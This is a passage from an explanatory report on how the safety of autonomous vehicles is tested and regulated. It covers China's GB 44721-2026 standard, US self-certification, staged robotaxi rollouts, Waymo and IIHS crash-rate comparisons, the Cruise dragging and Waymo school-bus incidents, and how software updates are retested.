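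### China's mandatory standard

China has gone further towards outside testing. Its standard GB 44721-2026 covers level 3 and level 4 systems in cars, buses and trucks. It applies to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027 and to all types from 1 July 2028, according to GlobalAutoRegs. *China Unveils First Mandatory Standards for L3, L4 Autonomous Driving* (Xiao and Ge, 2026) reports that the standard replaces a voluntary one from 2024.

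In China, manufacturers must run simulations, closed-course tests and road trials before deployment, as China Daily's *China unveils first mandatory safety rules for autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes. Others then review the company's ability to manage safety, audit its safety dossier, and run confirmatory tests in simulation, on a track and on roads, according to SESEC's *China Issues First Mandatory Standard for L3/L4 Automated Driving System*. The test scenarios reflect Chinese traffic.

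Those tests make it harder for a company to hide a common weakness behind a good dossier, but they cannot be large enough to check a crash rate. If testers ran 300 cases without a failure, they could put the failure rate for that mix of cases below 1%, which falls far short of showing a rate of one crash per million miles.

### Self-certification in the United States

In the US, a manufacturer certifies that its own vehicle meets the federal safety standards and can then put it on the road. The standards predate driverless cars and cover things like the controls a human driver needs. A robotaxi with a steering wheel and pedals can meet them even if its software drives badly.

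The main federal disputes have therefore been about the vehicle. Tesla began offering paid rides in its Cybercab, which has no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors, in September 2026. Within hours, NHTSA opened an audit of about 1,000 of the cars to examine how Tesla had decided that they met the standards, according to The Business Times' *Musk pushes regulatory limits with Tesla's Cybercab robotaxi service*. Zoox had earlier certified that its own vehicle, which also has no driving controls, met the standards, but it withdrew the claim after an NHTSA investigation. About a year later it received an exemption, which limits a company to 2,500 vehicles a year. The audit's finding on the Cybercab's compliance would not show whether the car brakes for a child.

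NHTSA is revising the old standards and separately drafting rules for driverless vehicles, but experts expect both to take longer than Tesla's timetable. The global regulation could influence that work. In January 2026 NHTSA asked for comments on the draft, including any conflicts with US standards and how the US position might relate to future domestic rules. Until new rules arrive, the three systems differ mainly in who has to be convinced before launch:

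| | Who checks the safety argument before launch | Tests by outsiders | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 185 | An approval authority | At the authority's discretion, to confirm the evidence | About the end of January 2027, if too few countries object |
| China | Outside reviewers | Simulation, track and road | July 2027 for new types |
| US federal rules | Nobody has to; the maker certifies the vehicle | None required | Already in force |

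States can add their own conditions. For example, Zoox's federal permission lets it charge passengers only in states that also allow it, and Nevada was the only such state when InsideEVs reported on the framework.

Sifakis told 肖 that the United States relies on companies' own statistics and so has no clear rules for proving safety. He thinks China's rules and compliance tests may slow the technology down but will be an advantage in the long run. But his work for CaoCao gives him a stake in the matter, and his objection about coverage also applies to the Chinese tests.

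### Marking one's own work

At Waymo, certified safety experts who did not develop the methods lead the team that writes the safety case, the method owners check it for accuracy, and another internal reviewer looks for bias. But they all work for a company that benefits from a release, and outsiders can't see the targets. Internal review can fail badly, as it did at Uber, whose poor risk assessment contributed to the crash in Tempe.

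Developers can reply that fixed public tests encourage companies to tune their systems to them. Suppose a regulator publishes 500 scenarios and a system fails 30 of them. The developer trains the network on those 30, and the next version passes all 500 but fails 25 of 500 new scenarios of the same types. The official failure rate has dropped from 6% to zero, but the real rate has dropped only to 5%.

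This is a strong argument for keeping the test cases secret but a much weaker one for hiding the targets. A regulator could announce that a system must show a failure rate below 5%, then draw new cases for each test. The developer would know what it had to achieve but couldn't train on the test cases.

The regulator would also have to limit the number of attempts. A system that fails 5% of cases has about a 5% chance of passing 59 in a row. If its developer can try ten times, with fresh cases each time, the chance of at least one pass rises to 39%.

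Published targets can still distort a company's behaviour when the company controls the measurement, as happened with disengagements. The remedy is to choose measures that an outsider can recalculate from the original records.

### What an independent assessor can check

An assessor doesn't need to understand the network, or even see its weights. The assessor does need to run the system and read the company's test records, which a company can allow on its own premises. With that access, a useful assessment could include the following:

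1. **Check the version.** The assessor compares a digital fingerprint of the tested software with that of the software in the cars. A different fingerprint means that the evidence may not apply.
2. **Check the targets.** Dated records show whether the company set each target before it saw the results, and which ones it later changed or waived.
3. **Rerun a random sample.** If 1% of the reported passes are wrong, rerunning 300 of them gives a 95% chance of finding at least one. Since results can vary between runs, the assessor should repeat any mismatch before calling it an error.
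4. **Add secret cases.** These should include small changes to cases the system has passed, and some from outside the company's own categories.
5. **Compare simulation with a track.** The assessor chooses the matched cases, with many near the system's limits. Changing the dummy's clothes helps to reveal a network that has learned to recognise the usual dummy.
6. **Recount the awkward events.** The assessor reviews excluded runs and a sample of takeovers without seeing how the company classified them. If the company excluded 40 runs in which the car got stuck, the assessor recalculates the results with all 40 as failures.

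These checks can show that a company reported its results accurately and that the system handles cases its developers didn't choose. But a few hundred extra runs can't confirm a death rate or rule out a rare failure. Testing also can't determine how much risk is reasonable. Someone with public authority has to decide that, and they can do so only if the company tells them its targets.

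## Removing the human driver in stages and retesting each update

After approving a release, a company can remove the human driver from only a few cars at first, check whether they behave as expected from the tests, and expand to more cars and streets if they do. It has to repeat part of this work for every software update, because an update can introduce new faults.

### From employee rides to public service

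Waymo's 2026 announcements show the usual order. The company first drives with a specialist on board, as it had begun doing with the new Hyundai Ioniq 5 by July. The cars then drive without a specialist but carry only employees, which was the plan for Denver, Las Vegas, San Diego and Tampa. Next, Waymo opens rides to members of the public from an interest list. That stage ran from February to August in Dallas, where it carried nearly 150,000 riders, and in Houston, where it carried more than 100,000. After that, anyone with the app could book a ride there. Waymo tests freeway driving separately, without a driver, before offering it to the public.

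Employees are a sensible choice for the first driverless rides because they are likely to report odd behaviour and know something about the risk. Pedestrians and other drivers haven't agreed to take part, so each stage also needs limits that protect them. Waymo's announcements give no mileage caps or conditions for advancing. A team's own plan might look like this, after a million supervised miles without a crash:

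| Stage | Riders | Area, weather and speed | Cars | Mileage cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Employees | 10 square miles, dry daylight, roads up to 35 mph | 20 | 100,000 |
| 2 | Invited public | The same | 60 | 300,000 |
| 3 | Anyone | The same | 200 | 1 million |
| Extensions | Employees first | Night, rain, faster roads or a new district, one at a time | 20 | Set separately for each |

If each car drives 150 miles a day, each of the first three stages takes about a month. That may be too short. A stage that runs only in July, for example, will include very few school buses.

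Adding one condition at a time makes it easier to find the cause of a new problem. Tesla extended its robotaxi hours in Austin from 10 p.m. to 11 p.m., and Elon Musk said the main obstacle to later hours was avoiding pets that are hard to see in the dark, according to the Los Angeles Times article *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026).

### How much risk a stage carries

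By the zero-failure rule, a million crash-free miles put the crash rate below about 3 per million, with 95% confidence. "Crash-free" must also exclude crashes that the supervising driver prevented. The first driverless stage then has at most this many expected crashes:

100,000 × 3 / 1,000,000 = 0.3

This is an average, and at that rate the stage has a 26% chance of at least one crash.

If stage 1 ends without a crash, the team has 1.1 million crash-free miles and an upper limit of 2.7 crashes per million miles. The team could then expect at most 0.8 crashes in stage 2 and 2.1 in stage 3. A crash in stage 2 would raise the limit to 4.7 / 1.4 = 3.4 per million, so the team should shorten stage 3 or find other evidence before starting it.

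This calculation holds only if the driverless miles resemble the supervised ones. Suppose 200,000 of the million supervised miles were at night. From those miles alone, we can conclude only that the night-time crash rate is below 15 per million miles. The expected number of crashes in a 100,000-mile night stage could therefore be as high as 1.5, five times the original figure.

Severe crashes also need separate treatment. A million miles without a serious injury gives the same limit of 3 per million miles, but Waymo's estimate for human drivers in its cities is 0.21 per million. Showing a rate that low through mileage alone would take about 14 million miles without a serious injury. The decision to remove the driver therefore depends on the scenario, track and simulation results as well as the road record.

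Before each stage begins, the team should write down what would stop it. Two crashes in the first 100,000 miles would be one good trigger, because the chance of at least two is less than 4% even if the true rate is 3 per million miles. Some single events should also stop the service, such as a car that drives on with a person trapped beneath it. A staged rollout should also let the team stop before a crash happens. Waymo paused its freeway service in May 2026 to fix how its cars handled construction sites, although federal data showed no incidents of that kind in Phoenix, according to *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*.

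Completing a stage without a crash is weak evidence that the system is safe. A system that averages 10 crashes per million miles has a 37% chance of completing 100,000 miles without one. The mileage cap limits how much harm such a system can do, but the team still needs other checks before it expands the deployment.

### Comparing predictions with the road

Favarò and colleagues describe road results as confirmation of predictions made before deployment. For this to work, the team has to record its predictions in advance, and the predictions should include events that happen often enough to be counted within one stage.

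Suppose simulation predicts 50 episodes of hard braking in 100,000 miles and the cars record 80. Chance would normally move the count by about 7, so the prediction was wrong even if nobody crashed. The cars may be driving in more difficult traffic than the simulation included, or they may be braking for hazards that aren't there. The team should find out which before it adds cars.

The predicted total can be correct even when the predictions for each cause are wrong. If the team predicts 30 hard stops for cars and 20 for pedestrians, but records 10 and 40, the total matches despite the inaccurate simulation of pedestrians.

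Individual crashes are also worth comparing with earlier tests. In January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica. According to preliminary NTSB findings in Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026), she came out quickly from between two queuing cars while the robotaxi was travelling at 17 mph. She reported minor injuries.

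As with NIEON, a reference driver that starts at 17 mph can't show whether a careful driver would have been going that fast beside a school queue. With a half-second reaction time and braking at 7 m/s², a car needs about 8 m to stop from 17 mph but less than 4 m from 10 mph.

### Waymo's crash record

Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five US metropolitan areas by the end of June 2026. The company compares its own crash rates with those of human drivers:

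| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Approximate 95% interval | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 0.58 to 0.78 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 0.23 to 0.37 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.002 to 0.03 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

Waymo's charts show the intervals as error bars. The ranges in the table come from applying the company's stated method to the approximate number of crashes.

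The human figures come from police reports and mileage for passenger vehicles in the same areas. Waymo leaves out freeways and weights the figures by where its cars drive. It also raises the human injury rate to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. Without that adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.56, and Waymo would still have 74% fewer injury crashes.

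San Francisco strongly affects the overall result because it accounts for 30% of Waymo's miles but more than half of the injury crashes that human drivers would have had over the same distance. If the human injury-crash rate in San Francisco were half of Waymo's estimate, the overall reduction would fall from 82% to 76%. The reduction in Los Angeles is lower, at 65%.

The serious-injury result is based on about three crashes, compared with 58 expected for human drivers. The reduction could be anywhere from 85% to 99%, allowing only for chance in Waymo's count. Waymo also marks a case as "unknown" if it can't get the police report in time. Two more serious crashes would lower the estimated reduction from 95% to 91%.

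Even 271 million miles are too few to establish Waymo's death rate, since human drivers would cause only about three deaths over that distance at the US average for 2025. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* notes that the company doesn't yet have enough miles to assess fatal crashes separately. The *Los Angeles Times* describes fatal crashes involving Waymo cars in San Francisco and Arizona, and another in Dallas in August 2026, after the period in the table. Waymo didn't appear to be at fault in any of them.

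Waymo's record varies by type of crash. It had 15 injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, compared with 404 expected for human drivers, and 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, compared with 169 expected. Front-to-rear crashes make up nearly half of its injury crashes. An independent study suggests that in most of them, another driver ran into the robotaxi.

### The insurers' study

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, compared Waymo's crashes from 2021 to 2024 with police-reported human crashes in the same areas and years (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026, *Rise of the machines*). To make the two sets comparable, the researchers read the accounts of Waymo's crashes and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police.

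They counted 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Smart Cities Dive gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, a reduction of 68%. With only 64 crashes, the uncertainty from chance alone runs from about 60% to 76%. That range doesn't account for misjudgements in sorting the crashes. Even if the researchers had missed as many reportable crashes as they found, Waymo's rate would be 37% below the human one.

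The study also found 81% fewer injury crashes, close to Waymo's own 82%. This agreement is reassuring because the IIHS built its own comparison, although the driverless mileage still came from Waymo. Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, and other vehicles rear-ended them 40% less often.

The reduction varied by city. It was 76% in Phoenix and 71% in Los Angeles but only 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, the rate was 4% higher than the human rate, though Waymo had driven relatively little there.

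The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Waymo didn't use freeways during the study, while 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes happen on them. Leaving them out could make Waymo look worse, because human crash rates per mile are usually lower on freeways. If freeways carried 40% of the miles behind the human figure, the human rate on other roads would be 5.3 crashes per million miles, and Waymo's would be 76% lower.

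The other limit is that empty cars have nobody inside to hurt. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California are now driven without a passenger. Airbag deployments depend much less on who is in the car, and Waymo reports the same 82% reduction for them. Empty cars therefore probably explain only a small part of the difference in injuries.

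### What the counts leave out

Waymo's comparison with human drivers leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car. If a robotaxi stops suddenly and two cars behind it hit each other, that crash isn't counted. This matches police data, which don't count an untouched vehicle as part of a crash either, but the total then misses some of the harm a robotaxi can cause.

Crash figures also leave out blocked streets and illegal manoeuvres that happen to end safely. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) cites Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, who warns that aggregate figures can work as publicity that plays down such events. Other critics told the outlet that new cars with costly sensors should beat a human fleet full of old cars and distracted drivers. They think the comparison mainly shows the value of automatic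 emergency braking. Waymo replies that it wants to measure the effect on today's roads. That aim is reasonable, but the results don't show how the software compares with a careful driver in a new car.

Raw crash counts can also make a system look more dangerous than it is. The *Los Angeles Times* found 219 reported Waymo crashes in Los Angeles County in 2025, up from 69 in 2024. The company had put many more cars on the road, so the increase is weak evidence of a higher crash rate. Of the 186 crashes reported so far in 2026, 82 happened while the Waymo was stopped.

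### Why other fleets have no crash rate

US companies have to report crashes but not mileage, and only Waymo volunteers its driverless miles. The IIHS found 50 crashes involving Cruise and 10 involving Zoox that people would probably have reported to the police. Nobody outside Zoox can tell whether its 10 crashes happened over a million miles, which would be a poor record, or over 10 million, which would be a good one.

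The federal records are also hard to use. In a letter to NHTSA, IIHS (2026) described duplicate records with conflicting details and accounts that companies had blacked out completely. The researchers discarded a quarter of the incidents because a person was driving, the car wasn't on a public road, or there had been no crash. They then judged 78% of the rest too minor to compare with human crashes. IIHS asked NHTSA to require monthly mileage by location, keep one up-to-date record for each crash, and record whether someone was controlling the car remotely or only advising it.

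### A pedestrian dragged by a Cruise car

The next three cases involve faults that a crash rate would reveal late or not at all. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company at the time. The driverless car braked, hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

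According to Cruise's November 2023 recall report to NHTSA, the software had classified the collision as a side impact, so the car tried to move out of traffic instead of staying where it was. Cruise estimated that a similar crash with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. A million-mile road test would have had a 1% to 10% chance of including one.

Simulation could have exposed the fault much more cheaply, but only if the runs continued after the first contact. Many tests, including the adaptive stress testing described earlier and the Michigan traffic test, end a run at a collision. A team could instead combine, for example, eight points of impact, five car speeds and six final positions of the person to get 240 cases. The car would pass only if it stayed still until somebody had confirmed that it was safe to move.

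The simulator also has to model a person under the car, whom the cameras may not see. A track test with a soft dummy would check whether the real sensors detect someone there. Hazard analysis could also have caught the fault, because engineers reviewing an automatic pull-over should ask who might be beside or under the car when the pull-over starts.

California's motor vehicle department suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash and accused the company of misrepresenting safety information. Cruise later agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million for omitting the dragging from crash reports. A regulator can't apply a stopping rule properly if the company doesn't report the event that should trigger it.

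### Robotaxis passing stopped school buses

In the US, drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm. In 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta drove around a stopped bus while children were getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation that October. The agency thought similar incidents had probably happened before, partly because Waymo's fleet was driving about two million miles a week.

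The cars had often stopped correctly and then moved too soon. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that set off again before the school bus had switched off its lights or retracted its arm. A test that ended when the car stopped would have passed these cars. The tester needs to keep the simulated bus in place for a minute or two and fail any car that moves before the signals end.

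*Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* reports that the recall covered software released on or after 20 August 2025 and before 5 November. These dates suggest that an update introduced the fault. If so, running the old and new versions side by side on school-bus scenarios could have caught it before release. Waymo finished updating the fleet on 17 November. By then, at two million miles a week, its cars could have driven about 25 million miles with the fault.

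The recall report also mentions features that keep Waymo's cars from holding up priority vehicles. A feature meant to help emergency vehicles may have made the cars leave school buses too soon. Testers should therefore run the school-bus cases after any change to how the cars make way for other vehicles.

Waymo said it believed the update made its cars better than human drivers around school buses (Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025). But the Austin school district told NHTSA about five more incidents in November. The district's letter to Waymo listed 19 violations and asked the company to stop driving when children were travelling to and from school. In an NHTSA email, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, Topka (2025) asked Waymo whether it would stop driving at those times and whether it had a fix. The district told CBS News that Waymo refused to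 stop (*NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*).

One later violation had a different cause. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a bus and asked a remote assistant whether the bus had active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past, according to the preliminary NTSB findings that Land Line reported. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

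Retesting the driving software alone would not have caught that mistake. The team also has to test the people who answer the cars' questions, for example by mixing recorded scenes with known answers into their normal work. If they answer 59 such scenes without a mistake, their error rate on scenes of that kind is probably below 5%. For a question this important, Waymo could also require a second assistant to agree before the car moves.

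In November 2026, NHTSA began examining whether the recall had worked, because most known incidents had happened after the fix. The review covers 2,895 vehicles, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and received no citations since March.

Waymo's chief safety officer also pointed out that human drivers in Austin commit more than 10,000 of these violations a year. Waymo had at least two dozen in the roughly five months to late January, a pace of nearly 60 a year. If its cars accounted for 1% of encounters with stopped buses, human drivers would have committed about 100 violations a year in the same encounters, or about 10 if the share were 0.1%. Waymo's claim therefore depends on the number of encounters, which it should publish. None of the Austin violations caused a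 collision, so crash rates would not have revealed the problem.

### Blocking emergency responders

In 2023, San Francisco's fire department logged dozens of cases in which driverless cars got in the way of its crews. On 17 August, a Cruise car entered an intersection on a green light and collided with a fire engine on an emergency call. The next day, California's motor vehicle department in effect sent Cruise back a stage by asking it to halve its fleet, to no more than 50 driverless cars by day and 150 at night.

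Cruise said buildings had hidden the fire engine, and its car had trouble predicting the engine's path because the engine was in the oncoming lane. A team can stage that encounter on a track with a real siren and a large vehicle coming round a blind corner on the wrong side of the road. The siren should be audible to the car before the vehicle is visible. Other cases need firefighters to take part, because crews use hoses, hand signals and parked engines in ways an engineer may not think of.

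Testing one car at a time also misses problems that appear only in a fleet. Suppose 20 remote assistants each need 30 seconds to answer a question, so together they can answer 40 a minute. That may be enough on a normal day, but if a power cut disables the traffic lights and 400 cars ask for help at once, the last one waits ten minutes and might block an ambulance. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco left Waymo cars stopped at intersections where the traffic lights were out.

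Before adding cars, a team should send its assistants a simulated surge of requests and measure the longest wait. Favarò and colleagues include deployment size in the context for each approval, so a release that is acceptable with 50 cars may need a new review at 500, even if the software is unchanged.

Little of this interference shows up in crash counts. The *Los Angeles Times* found only two Waymo crashes with first-responder vehicles in the county in 2026. A team should ask fire and police departments for their logs, since the car may not record that it delayed anyone.

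### What to retest after an update

When engineers change one hand-written rule, they can often trace which situations the change affects. Retraining a network changes many of its weights at once, so training it to wait for school buses could alter how it merges. A team therefore has to check for new errors in behaviors that seem unrelated to the fix.

After an update meant to fix a failure, the team should first rerun the scenario where the system failed, many times if the system behaves randomly. It should then test new variants that the developers didn't use for training. If the system failed to stop for a school bus, for example, these could include a hill, a second bus, low sun or a line of other cars driving past illegally. The team should then rerun its old scenarios, including the ones the system has always passed, and test the system on a fresh random sample of ordinary traffic.

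The most informative comparison is a paired run, in which both versions face the same scenario with the same random settings. Suppose the old version fails 200 of 10,000 scenarios and the new one fails 190. The totals look slightly better, but the pairs show more:

| | New version passes | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old version passes | 9,750 | 50 |
| Old version fails | 60 | 140 |

The update fixed 60 cases and broke 50. Somebody should examine the 50 new failures before release, because a new failure to stop for pedestrians would matter more than fixing several cases of slow merging.

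Paired runs also need fewer scenarios to show a real change. If the new version had fixed 10 cases and broken none, chance would produce such a one-sided result about once in 500 trials. If each version ran on a different set of scenarios, totals of 200 and 190 would be well within normal variation.

Some changes between the two versions will be random. The team can measure how many by running the old version twice on the same cases. If 30 cases change from pass to fail between those runs, then many of 50 new failures after an update may also be random. The team should rerun each of the 50 with both versions to see which failures persist in the new version but not the old.

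### A cut-in test with no cut-in

An old test can also stop working when the system changes. Suppose a simulated car starts 32 m ahead in the next lane, drives at 10 m/s and changes lane after 10 seconds. The old version of the system drives at 12 m/s, while the new one drives at 15 m/s:

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Distance gained on the other car in 10 seconds | 20 m | 50 m |
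| Position when the other car changes lane | 12 m behind it | Already past it |
| What the test measures | Response to a cut-in | Nothing |
| Recorded result | Pass | Pass |

If both cars are 4.5 m long, the other car pulls in about 9 m behind the new version. There is no crash, so a simple program records a pass. If this happens in 600 of 1,000 cut-in tests, the report will show 1,000 passes, although only 400 of the tests included a cut-in in front of the new version.

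To prevent this, the simulator can start the lane change when the gap reaches 12 m instead of after a fixed time. The checking program should also confirm that the other car was ahead when it began to move over, and mark the run "not tested" if it wasn't. As in the earlier cut-in listing, this condition should apply only at the start of the manoeuvre.

The corrected test is harder for the new version, which closes the gap at 5 m/s instead of 2 and so has to brake at about 1.0 m/s² instead of 0.17. The team should run both versions at their normal speeds to see how each would cope on the road, then at matching speeds to see whether the response to a cut-in has changed. The team also needs to find out why the new version drives 25% faster.

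### When earlier miles count for a new version

A team doesn't have to choose between resetting the mileage to zero with every update, as the zero-failure rule strictly requires, and adding up all the miles. It can justify something between the two by limiting how much worse the new version could be:

new crash rate ≤ old crash rate + rate of crashes that only the new version would have

Suppose the old version drove 10 million miles without a crash, which puts its crash rate below 0.3 per million miles. The team then runs both versions through 3 million simulated miles with the same mix of traffic and finds no case where only the new version crashes. That puts the rate of crashes added by the update below 1 per million miles, so the new version's total rate is below 1.3 per million. Each limit has 95% confidence, so both hold with at least 90% confidence.

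Most of the 1.3 comes from the comparison rather than the old miles. With 30 million simulated miles, the total would fall to 0.4. The total holds only if the simulator would reproduce every new crash, and a team has to support that assumption with matched track tests of the new version.

How much of the old record a team can use depends on what changed:

| Change | Use of earlier miles |
|---|---|
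| Passenger app, with identical driving software | Count them in full |
| Corrected map of one street | Count them elsewhere and retest that street |
| Hand-written rule for one situation | Count them if paired runs differ only in that situation |
| Retrained driving network | Use the sum above |
| New sensors or a new vehicle | Use them as background and return to supervised driving |

Waymo's use of specialists in the Ioniq 5 fits the last row. A team that relies on Zhao and colleagues' argument for combining miles must also leave the separate safety system unchanged.

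Waymo's 271 million miles span years of software releases, so the low crash rate is better evidence about the company's development process than about the current software. Waymo similarly argues that results from the road build confidence in the process behind later releases. The record is good evidence that a typical release will perform well, but a release can still have a fault, as the school-bus fault appeared while the overall crash rate was excellent.

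A large fleet can limit the damage from a bad update by installing it on a few cars first. Waymo added about 50 million miles to its record between April and June 2026, or 3.8 million a week. At that rate, an update that causes a dangerous error every 100,000 miles would cause about 38 in the first week if every car had it. Installing it on 5% of the cars for three days would reduce that to about one. The rest of the fleet can keep the old version, so the team can compare the two in the same weather and traffic. A fault that occurs once in 10 million miles would almost certainly not show up in so short a trial, so the team still needs to finish the paired tests before it updates the first car.
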